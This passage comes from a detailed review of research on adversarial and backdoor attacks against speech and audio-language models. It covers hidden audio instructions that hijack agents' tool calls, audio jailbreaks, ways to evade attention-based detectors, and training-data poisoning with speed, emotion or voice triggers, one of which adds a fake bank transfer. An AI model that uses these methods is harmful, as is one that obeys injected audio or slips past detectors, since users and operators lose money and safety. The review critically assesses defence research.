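A victim usually has no clean copy for comparison, and an interview with a little echo wouldn't seem suspicious, so the attack may well go unnoticed even if the change is audible. Researchers could test this by playing altered and ordinary recordings to people who don't know about the attack and asking whether anything sounds wrong. Futurism's description of the sound as "completely undetectable to the human ear" goes beyond the evidence.

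The user might also notice something wrong in the reply, because AudioHijack works by making the model write the planted sentence. A user who asked for a summary may see a strange remark about a download, but by then the application may already have carried out the action. If an agent processes voice messages automatically, there may be nobody reading its replies.

### Files and loudspeakers

Futurism also raises the possibility that a podcast playing in the background could take over a nearby phone. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They gave the models digital files and list real devices as a subject for future work. A real room would add its own echo to the artificial one. The noise that Sadasivan and colleagues played from a laptop failed completely until they prepared it for the changes that playback causes. AudioHijack's resemblance to room echo might help it survive playback, but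 it might also make it easier for a real room to disrupt.

The attack doesn't need a loudspeaker if the victim uploads the altered file. Even then, a video site or meeting service may compress the sound before the model receives it. The paper doesn't report how often the attack succeeds after such compression.

### Defences that Chen and colleagues tested

Written warnings did little to stop the attack. The team gave Voxtral Mini an explanation of how it worked, with examples of an ordinary exchange and a hijacked one. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour, and by more for the other two, refusals and phishing links.

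They also had the model check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary exchanges. It almost never caught a planted refusal, because a polite refusal looks like a normal answer to almost any request.

Another test checked recordings for fragility by hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the test missed altered recordings and wrongly flagged clean ones at equal rates, which ranged from 21% to 36%. Distorting the sound, for example by resampling or filtering it, separated altered from clean recordings even less well. All four distortions scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

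This doesn't show whether resampling would stop AudioHijack, because Chen and colleagues used the distortions to detect altered recordings, not to make them harmless. When Sadasivan and colleagues resampled computed noise that they had recorded in a room, it no longer controlled the model.

AudioHijack draws the model's attention away from the user's request and towards the recording. The best detector was a simple classifier that the team trained to recognise this shift. It found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Running it requires access to the model's internal weights, which the company operating the model has.

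The 98% would fall sharply in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If the test had equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one uploaded recording in 1,000 were altered, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack it found, so about 95% of its alarms would be wrong.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also work around it. Chen and colleagues made versions of the attack that drew less attention to the recording. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points, while the share that the detector caught fell from 93% to 69%. The detector would still catch most attacks, but an attacker who sends the recording to many people needs only some attempts to succeed.

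### WhisperInject

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes WhisperInject, an attack hidden in ordinary speech with a different aim. It makes a model respond to a spoken question about the weather with a harmful answer that its training should have prevented.

The attack has two stages, both of which need white-box access. In the first, the program repeatedly alters a sound and generates several replies. A judge model scores how much each reply helps with a harmful request, and the program makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. It repeats this until the model produces a harmful answer in its own words or the program reaches its limit. In the second stage, the program alters the weather question so that the model gives that answer. Dingeto and colleagues argue that a model is easier to steer towards its own phrasing than towards someone else's.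 They report no comparison, so the benefit of the first stage is uncertain.

They tested five open models with 23 requests from AdvBench and all 100 from JailbreakBench. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, according to three automated judges. The last column gives every request equal weight.

| Judge | AdvBench sample | JailbreakBench | All 123 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
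| StrongREJECT | 70.5 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| BeaverTails classifier | 75.6 | 59.0 | 62.1 |

The paper's headline range of 60% to 78% appears to weight the two collections equally, although one has more than four times as many requests as the other. Even with that weighting, the lowest average is 58% rather than 60%. If each request is weighted equally, the range is 51% to 76%.

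The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. On Phi-4-multimodal, the first stage found a sufficiently harmful answer for only 40% of the JailbreakBench requests, but Llama Guard labelled 73% of the final answers unsafe. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 34% as successful. Many of the answers Llama Guard flagged may therefore have been unpleasant or partly harmful without giving much help.

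The listening evidence is also weak. Six people heard the altered recordings and recognised the spoken weather question every time. But the test quoted that question, so they knew what to listen for, and nobody asked them whether they heard noise or distortion. At the quietest setting, the change could reach about 20% of the largest value an audio file can hold, twice the peak of the louder noise that Sadasivan and colleagues used. The estimated intelligibility was 0.70 out of 1. People can often follow speech through obvious noise, so these results don't show that the attack is hard to notice.

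Dingeto and colleagues imagine a viral video that makes millions of devices produce harmful content or carry out malicious actions. They tested only whether the attack could produce harmful text, and acknowledge that they didn't test playback through the air, compression or background noise. It is unclear what an attacker would gain by giving dangerous instructions to a stranger who asked about the weather. The attack makes more sense as a jailbreak, because the transcript of the request contains only a harmless question and would pass a filter that checked nothing else. A filter on the model's answer could still catch the harmful text.

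### Spoken instructions to agents

An attacker without the model's weights can instead speak the instruction, the method that failed on PandaGPT. This simpler attack is more practical against newer models because they understand speech much better and are often trained to follow spoken requests.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio, by playing a third party's instruction while the user was speaking. The models could call simulated tools for tasks such as controlling a home or managing money. The attackers had only black-box access. They worded the instruction to seem like a new or more important task and adjusted its loudness and speed so that the model could pick it out from the user's speech.

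Liu and colleagues used ten methods of three kinds to keep the user from understanding the instruction. Some moved the voice into ultrasound, as DolphinAttack did. Others distorted it until it resembled background noise. The rest left it audible but used very fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language. A person may ignore a few words in a language they don't know, but a model trained on many languages can interpret and follow them.

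The average success rate on Gemini 3 Pro was 69.1%. This result is more relevant to closed products than AudioHijack's results are, because the attackers needed no access to Gemini's weights or to a similar open model. But success meant that the model issued the wrong tool call in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues caution that a real product might not carry out the action, for example because it asks the user first. This caution is in some tension with their description of the results as "realistic lower bounds".

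The researchers also tried some of the attacks on volunteers using a Doubao phone, a commercial device with a built-in agent, and reported the problem to the companies concerned. The volunteers found some of the instructions hard to notice or understand. This suggests that an attacker may be able to find a method that suits a particular place, such as distorted speech in a noisy car. It doesn't show that the attacks are imperceptible, because each method is conspicuous in some settings.

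### Criminal use

No criminal use of AudioHijack, WhisperInject or a similar hidden instruction appears to be on record. The OECD database entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) classifies AudioHijack as an "AI Incident" that directly led to harm, but an AI system wrote that classification. The entry describes the researchers' demonstration and names no victim.

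Doug Szajda, a computer scientist who studies attacks on voice systems, also describes attempts to trick commercial ones as mainly proofs of concept, according to a University of Richmond article. Some attacks could have gone unreported because the victims didn't notice them. Companies could look for these in their records, because AudioHijack leaves the planted sentence in the model's reply and any unauthorised action in the list of tool calls.

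## One attack signal reused across languages

Preparing one AudioHijack recording took up to two hours of computing, so an attacker would gain a lot from a sound that also worked when the victim spoke another language. In the attacks covered here, the attacker's sound stays the same while either the victim's speech or the model changes, unlike in Multi-AudioJail, where the user translated the request.

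A sound that attackers computed with English recordings may have no effect when somebody speaks French. An attack on a free, public multilingual speech recogniser may also fail on a private version that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on the one language its customers speak. Experiments that change the speech provide little evidence about what happens when the model changes, and vice versa.

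### Silencing Qwen2-Audio in five languages

In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues computed a sound about two thirds of a second long. When they placed it before a recording, a medium-sized version of Whisper transcribed nothing. The sound worked less well on larger versions. Ma, Qian and colleagues extended the attack to audio-language models in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), but these models needed a sound of about three seconds.

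A language model ends each answer with a marker that means "finished". With white-box access, the team looked for a sound *a* that makes the model produce this marker first:

maximise P( first output is the end marker | *a* followed by *x* ), averaged over recordings *x*

The recordings were 2,864 clips of English audiobooks, which the model was always told to transcribe. The team then added the finished sound to the start of clips from FLEURS, a collection in which people read translations of the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of clips for which Qwen2-Audio returned nothing.

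| Instruction | English | French | German | Japanese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribe | 100.0 | 92.0 | 74.0 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| Translate into French | 100.0 | 92.0 | 58.7 | 88.9 | 99.8 |
| Identify the speaker's gender | 100.0 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 77.9 |

A sound made with English speech also works on other languages, though unevenly. Similarity to English doesn't explain the differences, because German is the closest relative of English in the table and was the hardest to silence under two of the three instructions. The figures appear to come from a single sound, and another sound might work better on German and worse on Chinese.

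The sound also worked on other English recordings. When the model was told to transcribe, the sound silenced it on 96.7% of clips from TED talks and 98.0% of clips from British television. The attack silenced a second model, Granite-Speech, on 98.5% of English clips when the model chose the most probable word at each step, but on only 46.0% when it compared several candidate sentences. The team didn't test Granite-Speech in other languages.

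Ma and colleagues did not limit the loudness of the sound in the table. A much quieter version still silenced 98.3% of the English audiobook clips, but they report no results for it in other languages. They call the quieter version imperceptible but did not test it on listeners. They also supplied all the audio as files, so the results apply to someone who uploads a recording, for example to keep a moderation system from getting a transcript. A platform could catch the simplest form of this attack by flagging any recording that contains speech but has an empty transcript.

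Redirecting the model is harder to spot than silencing it. The team computed another sound that made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when it was told to translate it into French. Without the sound, language-identification software gave the answers an average 81% probability of being French. With it, the probability of English was 96%, and the word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% for an ordinary transcription request. The sound worked equally well against an instruction to translate into Chinese, which the team hadn't used to compute it. But every recording in this test was in English, so it isn't known whether redirection also works with other spoken languages, as silencing does.

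### One insult in several languages

Speech translation allows another kind of reuse. A speech at an international conference may reach listeners in six languages, and an attacker might want them all to hear the same insult. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a single altered recording. They mainly targeted the large version of Seamless, Meta's translation model, with white-box access. (A different Liu led *Piggybacking on Perception*.)

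For each recording *x*, they computed a perturbation δ that made the model output the insult in every language of a chosen set:

minimise the sum of L( f(*x* + δ, *l*), *y*ₗ ) over languages *l* in the set, subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

Here *l* is the language the listener has selected, and *y*ₗ is the insult in that language. The researchers then asked the model to translate the same altered recording into languages outside the set. The languages in this experiment are therefore the ones the model translates into, not the ones the speaker uses. Each perturbation was made for one recording, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on anyone else's speech.

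The next table shows how many of 60 attempts succeeded (12 recordings with five insults each). The first column lists the languages used to compute the perturbation.

| Languages used | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
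| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

The team never used Italian or Spanish to compute a perturbation, yet as they added other languages, success rose from 23% to 88% in Italian and from 37% to 92% in Spanish. The scoring was fairly lenient. A translation passed if software rated its meaning at least as close to the insult as the lowest-scoring of six rewordings by ChatGPT. With four languages, translations averaged a similarity to the insult of 0.92 out of 1 in English but only 0.70 in Italian, so many of the Italian ones were probably looser versions of it.

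The altered recordings also sounded poor, scoring about 1.4 on PESQ, the quality measure on which AudioHijack scored 3.16. When the team cut the maximum size of the change to a tenth, the score rose to about 2.3 and the attack succeeded less often. Adding languages still helped. Success in Spanish rose from 20 of 60 with English alone to 33 of 60 with three languages.

Liu and colleagues also generated music that the models translated as an insult. This is closer to a reusable signal, because an attacker can play the same piece at any event without a recording of the speaker. The attack succeeded in about 56% of 1,200 tests on Seamless and NVIDIA's translation model Canary, in a small room with the loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone. The team repeated only six pieces for each attack, and a conference hall would have longer echoes and people talking over the music.

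### Is there a shared meaning space?

Liu and colleagues attribute their results to a meaning space that the languages share. A multilingual translation model may give a sentence similar internal vectors whatever language it is in, and only later turn those vectors into French or Mandarin words. A perturbation that moves a recording's vectors to the region for an insult would then make the model produce the insult in any language.

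If attackers use only English, the perturbation may exploit some quirk in how the model writes English. Each language they add leaves fewer quirks to exploit, because the same perturbation has to work for every language, and this brings the vectors closer to the shared meaning. Averaging over simulated distortions worked similarly for the noise played from a laptop.

The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by measuring where the vectors moved. In the table, adding Mandarin raised success in Italian from 14 to 34, although the two languages are unrelated. This counts against the rival explanation that related languages share words and grammar.

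Longer optimisation is a stronger alternative explanation. The published procedure stops once every translation matches its target or it reaches a maximum number of steps. A perturbation for English alone can therefore stop early, while one for four languages usually has to continue until all four match. The extra steps might make the perturbation more effective in every language. Consistent with this, success in English rose from 52 to 58 when the team added Mandarin. A fair control would optimise on English alone for as many steps as the four-language version needed. If that worked equally well in Italian and Spanish, there would be little reason to credit the extra languages.

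The most direct test would compare the vectors of an altered recording with those of the insult spoken in a language outside the set. If the attack worked in Italian but the recording's vectors were no closer to those of the Italian insult than they were before the alteration, a shared meaning space would be a poor explanation.

Silencing the model is weak evidence either way, because its end marker is the same in every language and a sound can trigger it without conveying any meaning. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues used recordings in two languages to compute sounds meant to silence the model in one language but not the other. The table shows the percentage of recordings for which Qwen2-Audio returned nothing.

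| Language to silence | Language to leave alone | Silenced as intended | Silenced by mistake | Silenced as intended, quieter sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | French | 85.4 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| French | English | 62.1 | 2.6 | 32.5 |
| English | Chinese | 85.4 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| Chinese | English | 92.6 | 0.0 | 63.7 |

Qwen2-Audio must therefore keep information about which language it is hearing. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the model no longer has information about the language by the time it writes its answer. The model could still have a shared meaning space, since a model can represent both what a sentence means and what language it is in. Attackers can use the language information to make a sound that denies service to speakers of one language, though much less reliably if the sound has to be quiet.

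Liu and colleagues claim that the speaker's language hardly matters for attacks on Seamless, which holds for their loudest perturbations but less clearly for the quietest. At the quietest setting, success ranged from 25 of 60 for Spanish recordings to 43 of 60 for Mandarin ones, a wider range than the 30 to 42 between output languages. However, there were only two recordings per spoken language, so the differences could come from the recordings themselves.

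### From a public model to its private versions

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack computed on a public model also works on a fine-tuned version of it. They fine-tuned four multilingual speech recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, separately on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker could read the public model's weights but had no access to the fine-tuned model, even to test a recording before the attack. For each recording, the attacker computed a perturbation that made the public model's transcript as wrong as possible, then gave the altered recording to the fine-tuned model.

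The fine-tuned models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% on clean recordings to 92.6% on altered ones. The same attack raised the public models' average to about 136%, so fine-tuning offered some protection, but the transcripts were still unusable. The signal-to-noise ratio was at least 27 dB. Based on software measurements, the team expects the added noise to be faintly audible in pauses.

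Ordinary noise doesn't explain the attack's effect. In a separate test on three of the fine-tuned Polish models, babble with about 16 times the power of the attack noise raised the word error rate by only 3 to 10 points.

The two Whisper models often failed by inventing text. One turned a Portuguese sentence about a late train into a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The other two recognisers mostly got individual words wrong or broke them into fragments. Invented text is more dangerous because it can be fluent, so a reader who hasn't heard the recording may not notice the error.

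Fine-tuning two models on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech instead of 30 lowered the word error rate under attack by only 4 or 5 points, to about 82%. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the public one, and ordinary training corrects only errors on ordinary speech, so other weaknesses can remain. By contrast, in *Hearing the Unspoken*, noise computed for one recogniser barely affected a small version of Whisper, which has a different design and training. Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret is therefore of limited use if anyone can download the model it started from.

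Nafez and colleagues computed each perturbation from the recording they then altered, so the language of the speech never changed. They tried only to make the transcript wrong, and didn't test whether an attacker could make the private model output a chosen sentence, which is harder.

### Training against attacks on the public model

The standard defence is adversarial training. During fine-tuning, the developer also trains the model on attacked recordings paired with their correct transcripts, and keeps computing new attacks against the model as it changes. This lowered the average word error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%.

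TransferBreaker, the defence that Nafez and colleagues propose, instead concentrates on attacks that are likely to transfer. About half of its training attacks target the unchanging public model. The rest target the public and private models together. It minimises

L( f(*x*), *y* ) + λ₁ L( f(*x* + δ), *y* ) + λ₂ × (mean squared distance between *h*(*x* + δ) and *h*₀(*x*))

where *y* is the correct transcript. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and attacked speech. In the third, *h* gives the private model's internal vectors and *h*₀ the public model's. This term penalises the private model if an attack moves its vectors away from those that the public model gives the clean recording. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

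The table shows the average word error rate across the four recognisers, in per cent, first for clean recordings and then for attacked ones.

| Training | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.1 / 81.3 | 14.8 / 91.8 | 24.3 / 104.6 | 16.4 / 92.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 13.4 / 34.7 | 18.4 / 41.2 | 29.0 / 52.6 | 20.3 / 42.8 |
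| TransferBreaker | 12.8 / 21.8 | 17.0 / 24.2 | 26.9 / 37.6 | 18.9 / 27.8 |

TransferBreaker did better than standard adversarial training on both measures, but recognisers using it still got more than a quarter of the words wrong under attack. It also raised the word error rate on clean speech by an average of 2.5 points, ranging from almost nothing to 4.6 points depending on the recogniser and language. Before fine-tuning, the public models had an average word error rate of 24.5% on the same clean recordings. A company using TransferBreaker would therefore lose about three tenths of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning.

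TransferBreaker's loss of accuracy on clean speech can disappear when recordings are imperfect. After compression of the kind used in mobile calls, it made fewer errors in Polish than ordinary fine-tuning on all three recognisers tested, so the results on clean speech may overstate the loss for a company that transcribes phone calls. Training takes longer, at 5.2 hours per pass through the data for one Whisper model, compared with 2.9 for standard adversarial training and 0.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The defence adds no computation once the model is in use.

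Much of TransferBreaker's advantage depends on the attacker computing the attack on the public model, as the defence assumes. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to another copy of the public model, using different recordings in the same language, and compute the attack on that copy. In Polish and Portuguese, this raised TransferBreaker's average word error rate to 43.1%, only slightly below the 45.0% for standard adversarial training. When the attacker had white-box access to the private model, word error rates were between 54.5% and 61.0%, and neither defence was clearly better.

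The results are still useful for companies that fine-tune public models, because TransferBreaker makes the simplest attack, which also requires the fewest resources, much less damaging. Smaller tests in Finnish and Vietnamese, each with under three hours of original training speech, gave similar results. The defence cut the word error rate under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% in Finnish and from 94.3% to 34.6% in Vietnamese.

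### Imitating a speaker across languages

A speaker verification system checks who is talking, for example before a bank gives a caller access to an account. It turns the voice into a vector and compares it with one stored when the customer enrolled. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems without any recording of the victim. They assumed only that the system reveals a similarity score after each attempt.

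Hwang and colleagues trained a speech generator to turn speaker vectors back into voices, then used the scores to search for a vector close to the victim's. The attack success rate reached 91.65% with 50 attempts. They also report that the attack works across languages, which they attribute to searching features of the voice instead of the words.

That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't support the idea of a shared meaning space, because the attack doesn't depend on what anyone says. The attacker can reuse the speech generator but must search for a new sound for each victim. This search relies on the similarity score, which a service could withhold, but the team warns that some services send the score in their network traffic even when the user sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

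### Untested languages

Ma and colleagues made their silencing sound with English speech and tried it on French, German, Japanese and Chinese. They didn't try the reverse, such as a sound made with Japanese speech and tried on English. The translation experiments covered English, Mandarin, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the fine-tuning experiments covered Polish, Portuguese, Arabic, Finnish and Vietnamese. None of these three studies included Russian, Korean, Turkish or any language of South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, such as Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Extending the silencing test would be fairly easy, because the sound already exists and FLEURS contains recordings in 102 languages.

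A harder gap to fill is whether one attack sound still works when both the language and the model change. For example, an attacker might compute a sound on public Whisper with English speech, then play it just before Polish speech that a company transcribes with a version fine-tuned on Polish. Ma and colleagues tested new languages on the same model. Nafez and colleagues tested a different model, but they computed a new perturbation for every recording. Multiplying the two studies' success rates wouldn't reliably predict how often this attack works, because fine-tuning on Polish might remove the weakness that let a sound computed on English work on Polish speech.

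## Voices and sounds planted as triggers in training

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses the model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the training data, or with a model that others will download, so that the finished model misbehaves when a chosen trigger is present and otherwise acts normally.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a voice assistant on a public collection of recordings. Somebody has added a few dozen harmful requests to the collection, each slightly sped up and paired with a helpful answer. The finished assistant refuses harmful requests at normal speed, so it passes the company's tests. Anyone who knows the trigger can speed up a recording of a harmful request and get an answer.

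According to *You Are the Trigger*, most earlier work on audio backdoors used small models that sort speech into a few categories. The triggers included ultrasound, birdsong and the echo of a particular room.

### Five triggers in *Hidden in the Noise*

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors in three audio-language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. Their dataset, AudioSafe, has 2,000 items in nine categories of harm, such as fraud and malware. They altered 5% of the training recordings (at most 100) and paired them with answers that complied with the harmful requests. The other harmful requests were still paired with refusals, and 1,000 ordinary chat examples helped preserve normal conversation.

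The team tested five triggers in separate experiments: a change of speed, an emotional sound, background noise, an accent and a change of volume. The table shows average percentages for the three models. AdvBench was not used in training, so its results show whether a backdoor works on new requests.

| Trigger | AudioSafe, harmful answers with trigger | AudioSafe, refusals without trigger | AdvBench, harmful answers with trigger | AdvBench, refusals without trigger |
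| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Emotion | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Noise | 88.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Accent | 51.1 | 98.9 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Volume | 4.9 | 89.6 | 6.7 | 70.3 |

Speed, emotion and noise worked almost perfectly as triggers. The effect of speed, at least, must come from the poisoned training, because Cheng and colleagues found that faster speech barely changed how often an ordinary Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers.

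In the paper's formula, the emotion trigger is a quiet sound added to the recording, as with background noise, rather than a change in how the words are read. The emotion result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to react to a sad or angry speaker.

Accent worked as a trigger on 78% of AudioSafe requests to MiniCPM-o but on only 34% and 41% of those to the two Qwen models. On AdvBench it hardly worked, and the models refused only 55% of requests without the accent. If most of the remaining answers were harmful, the accent added less than 10 percentage points to the share of harmful answers, and the training mainly weakened refusals with or without the accent.

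Volume did not work as a trigger at any tested share of poisoned data. Lin and colleagues conclude that audio encoders are less sensitive to loudness, which is plausible because a speech recogniser has to treat loud and quiet speech alike. But the figures are odd, because the models refused only 70% of AdvBench requests at normal volume, yet gave harmful answers to only 7% at the altered volume. Some answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful.

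The paper's "clean accuracy" is the share of harmful requests refused without the trigger. It doesn't measure how well the models still transcribe speech or answer ordinary questions. The team also found that training loss followed nearly the same course with and without poisoned data. This makes the attack harder to notice during training, although a developer wouldn't normally have a clean run for comparison.

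The emotion trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time with only 3% of the data poisoned. The experiment varied the percentage but not the size of the dataset, so it doesn't show whether an attacker targeting a company with 100,000 recordings would need to poison thousands of them or still only about 100.

Anyone who fully controls a model can train it to stop refusing and needs no trigger. A backdoor is useful only when somebody else runs the model and believes it is safe. The attacker must also come back as a user and make the harmful request.

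The survey of audio jailbreaks by Feng and colleagues credits a second paper, by Yu and colleagues, with showing that emotion and accent work as backdoor triggers. The citation appears to be a mistake, because it leads to *Now You Hear Me*, in which Yu and colleagues used stories and speaking styles to jailbreak models that nobody had tampered with. The evidence for these two triggers in audio-language models therefore comes from Lin and colleagues alone, and it is weak for accent.

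### A backdoor for one person's voice

Antipov (2026) describes a speech recogniser that secretly adds a bank transfer to one person's words. The article, *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* ("You said 'hello' and the AI heard 'transfer $5,000'"), was published in October 2026 and reports on *You Are the Trigger*, a paper by a team at Imperial College London. The trigger is the victim's natural voice, so the attacker doesn't have to play a sound or alter a recording once the model is in use. The attacker does need some public recordings of the victim and a way to fine-tune the model the victim will use, for example as an insider or a model supplier.

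The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to tell speakers apart while it continues to transcribe them, by minimising

L(transcript) + λ × L(speaker)

Here L(speaker) is the loss for identifying who is talking, and λ sets its weight. In the second stage, the attacker pairs the victim's recordings with altered transcripts and other people's recordings with correct ones.

The team used two minutes of real speech from each victim and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. On Whisper medium, the two real minutes alone gave a success rate of 73%, and adding the cloned speech raised it to 90%. Using four or six real minutes made almost no further difference. The team always tested on real recordings from sessions not used in training.

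The simplest version of the attack replaces everything the victim says with a fixed phrase. The main victim was the actor Judi Dench, who has many recordings in a public collection of celebrity speech. The table shows how often, in per cent, the phrase appeared for her and four other actors.

| Model | Judi Dench | Four other actors, average | Four other actors, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper small | not reported | 25.9 | 6.0–66.1 |
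| Whisper medium | 90.2 | 59.8 | 48.5–70.6 |
| Whisper large | 99.5 | 86.8 | 70.7–96.0 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 61.9 | 38.1–80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 | 32.0 | 8.3–50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 20.5 | 3.8–43.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | not reported | 18.0 | 5.2–48.3 |
| Voxtral Mini | not reported | 19.0 | 6.8–24.3 |

The paper's headline figures, 90.2% for Whisper and 97.0% for NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet, are for Dench. The attack was less successful on average for the other actors, and much less successful on the audio-language models. Dench's voice may be unusually distinctive, or the team's settings may have suited it because most of their experiments used her voice. Among the three sizes of Whisper, the larger models were easier to compromise.

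Other people seldom set off the backdoor. The phrase appeared in 1.7% of other speakers' recordings on Whisper medium and in none on Parakeet. But with Naomi Watts as the victim, the 16 people whose voices most resembled hers triggered Whisper medium 10.9% of the time. Other speakers triggered the Qwen models far more often on unfamiliar material. On FLEURS, the collection of read sentences that Ma and colleagues used, the 3B version produced the phrase for 26% of other speakers' recordings, which a company would soon notice.

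The tampering also made ordinary transcription worse. Whisper medium's word error rate on FLEURS rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, while Parakeet's rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%. A buyer who compared the compromised Whisper with the official version on new recordings would probably notice that something was wrong but not be able to identify the problem.

### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

In another version, the recogniser transcribed the victim's words and then added a request to transfer $5,000. The team passed the transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, where a program checked whether the money moved. Whisper medium added the request to 93.2% of Dench's recordings. The agents then made the transfer in 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus) of cases. Multiplying the averages suggests that roughly 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a payment. The abstract gives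 96.9% for adding the request and a maximum of 87.5% for carrying it out, but neither figure matches the detailed results.

These agents had no way to know from the text that the user hadn't asked for the payment.

The recogniser can also reverse the victim's meaning by adding or removing "not". This is harder to learn because the correct change depends on the sentence. The attack succeeded on 35% of suitable recordings, but only 13% when the team skipped the first training stage. It also nearly tripled Whisper's word error rate on FLEURS, to 19.7%.

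The backdoor mostly kept working in everyday sound conditions. Moderate reverberation, or noise 10 dB quieter than the speech, lowered the success rate for the fixed phrase from 90% to between 81% and 84%. Keeping only the frequencies that a telephone line carries lowered the average to 53%, and results varied greatly between three training runs. An attack on a telephone banking service would therefore be much less dependable, unless the attacker also trained the model on telephone-quality speech.

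### What a transcript can reveal

Transcripts leave out acoustic triggers as well as tone of voice, but the recogniser's internal vectors still hold information about who spoke. A simple classifier using the final layer of Whisper's encoder could separate Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy, even without the first training stage. That stage made her identity one of the most prominent features in the vectors. Copying a single late layer from a model trained in two stages into one trained in a single stage made the phrase appear in 12 of 16 recordings where it had been missing.

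A transcript may still reveal the attack's other parts. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the harmful request remains in the words, so a filter that reads transcripts could block it however fast the speaker talks. In the voice backdoor, the false payment request appears in the transcript, but it looks like something the user said. Somebody would have to listen to the recording, or run it through a recogniser from an unrelated source, to discover that the user didn't say it. A missing "not" would be harder to identify as an attack because recognisers make that kind of mistake anyway.

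Ordinary testing has a similar blind spot. A backdoor for one executive's voice won't appear in tests that don't include that executive.

### Searching for the trigger

Lin and colleagues tested software that keeps human speech and removes background sound. This cut the success rate of the noise trigger from 88.7% to 1.3%, but the speed trigger still worked 83% of the time and the emotion trigger 76%. Filtering also can't remove a trigger that is a speaker's voice, because the recogniser needs the speech.

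Blending the compromised model's weights with those of a clean copy almost eliminated the emotion trigger, but the speed trigger still worked 61% of the time. The blending also made Qwen2.5-Omni give invented or irrelevant answers.

A different approach looks for unusual behaviour when someone alters a recording. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a detector that sees only the model's answers. It makes two kinds of change to each recording:

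- It mixes in other sounds until the original content is hard to recognise. A normal recording usually gets a new label, while a strong trigger may keep forcing the old one.
- It distorts the recording slightly without changing its content. A normal recording usually keeps its label, while a delicate trigger may stop working.

The detector learns the normal pattern from clean recordings and flags departures from it. When tuned so that both kinds of error were equally common, it missed an average of 4.54% of triggered recordings across seven backdoor attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of clean ones. Because attacks are rare in ordinary use, most of its alarms would be false, as with the AudioHijack detector.

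Wang and colleagues tested the detector on models that choose from a fixed list of labels. Checking whether the label changed has no obvious equivalent for long transcripts, because any distortion can change a word or two. The voice backdoor might also escape the second check, since it survived mild noise and echo about as well as speech normally does.

Developers can instead search the training data for poisoned recordings. Many filters look for a separate group among the model's internal vectors for the recordings. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* that in a model trained on several tasks, such as transcription and recognising emotion, the vectors grouped mainly by task, and those for poisoned recordings didn't separate cleanly from the rest.

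*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) reports that moderate poisoning was enough for strong results, while heavy poisoning sharply reduced accuracy on clean speech. An attacker who poisons heavily may therefore be easier to catch.

### Shared models and datasets

Developers routinely build on encoders and models that others have published. Whether a backdoor in one of these survives depends on which part the developer reuses and how much further the developer trains it.

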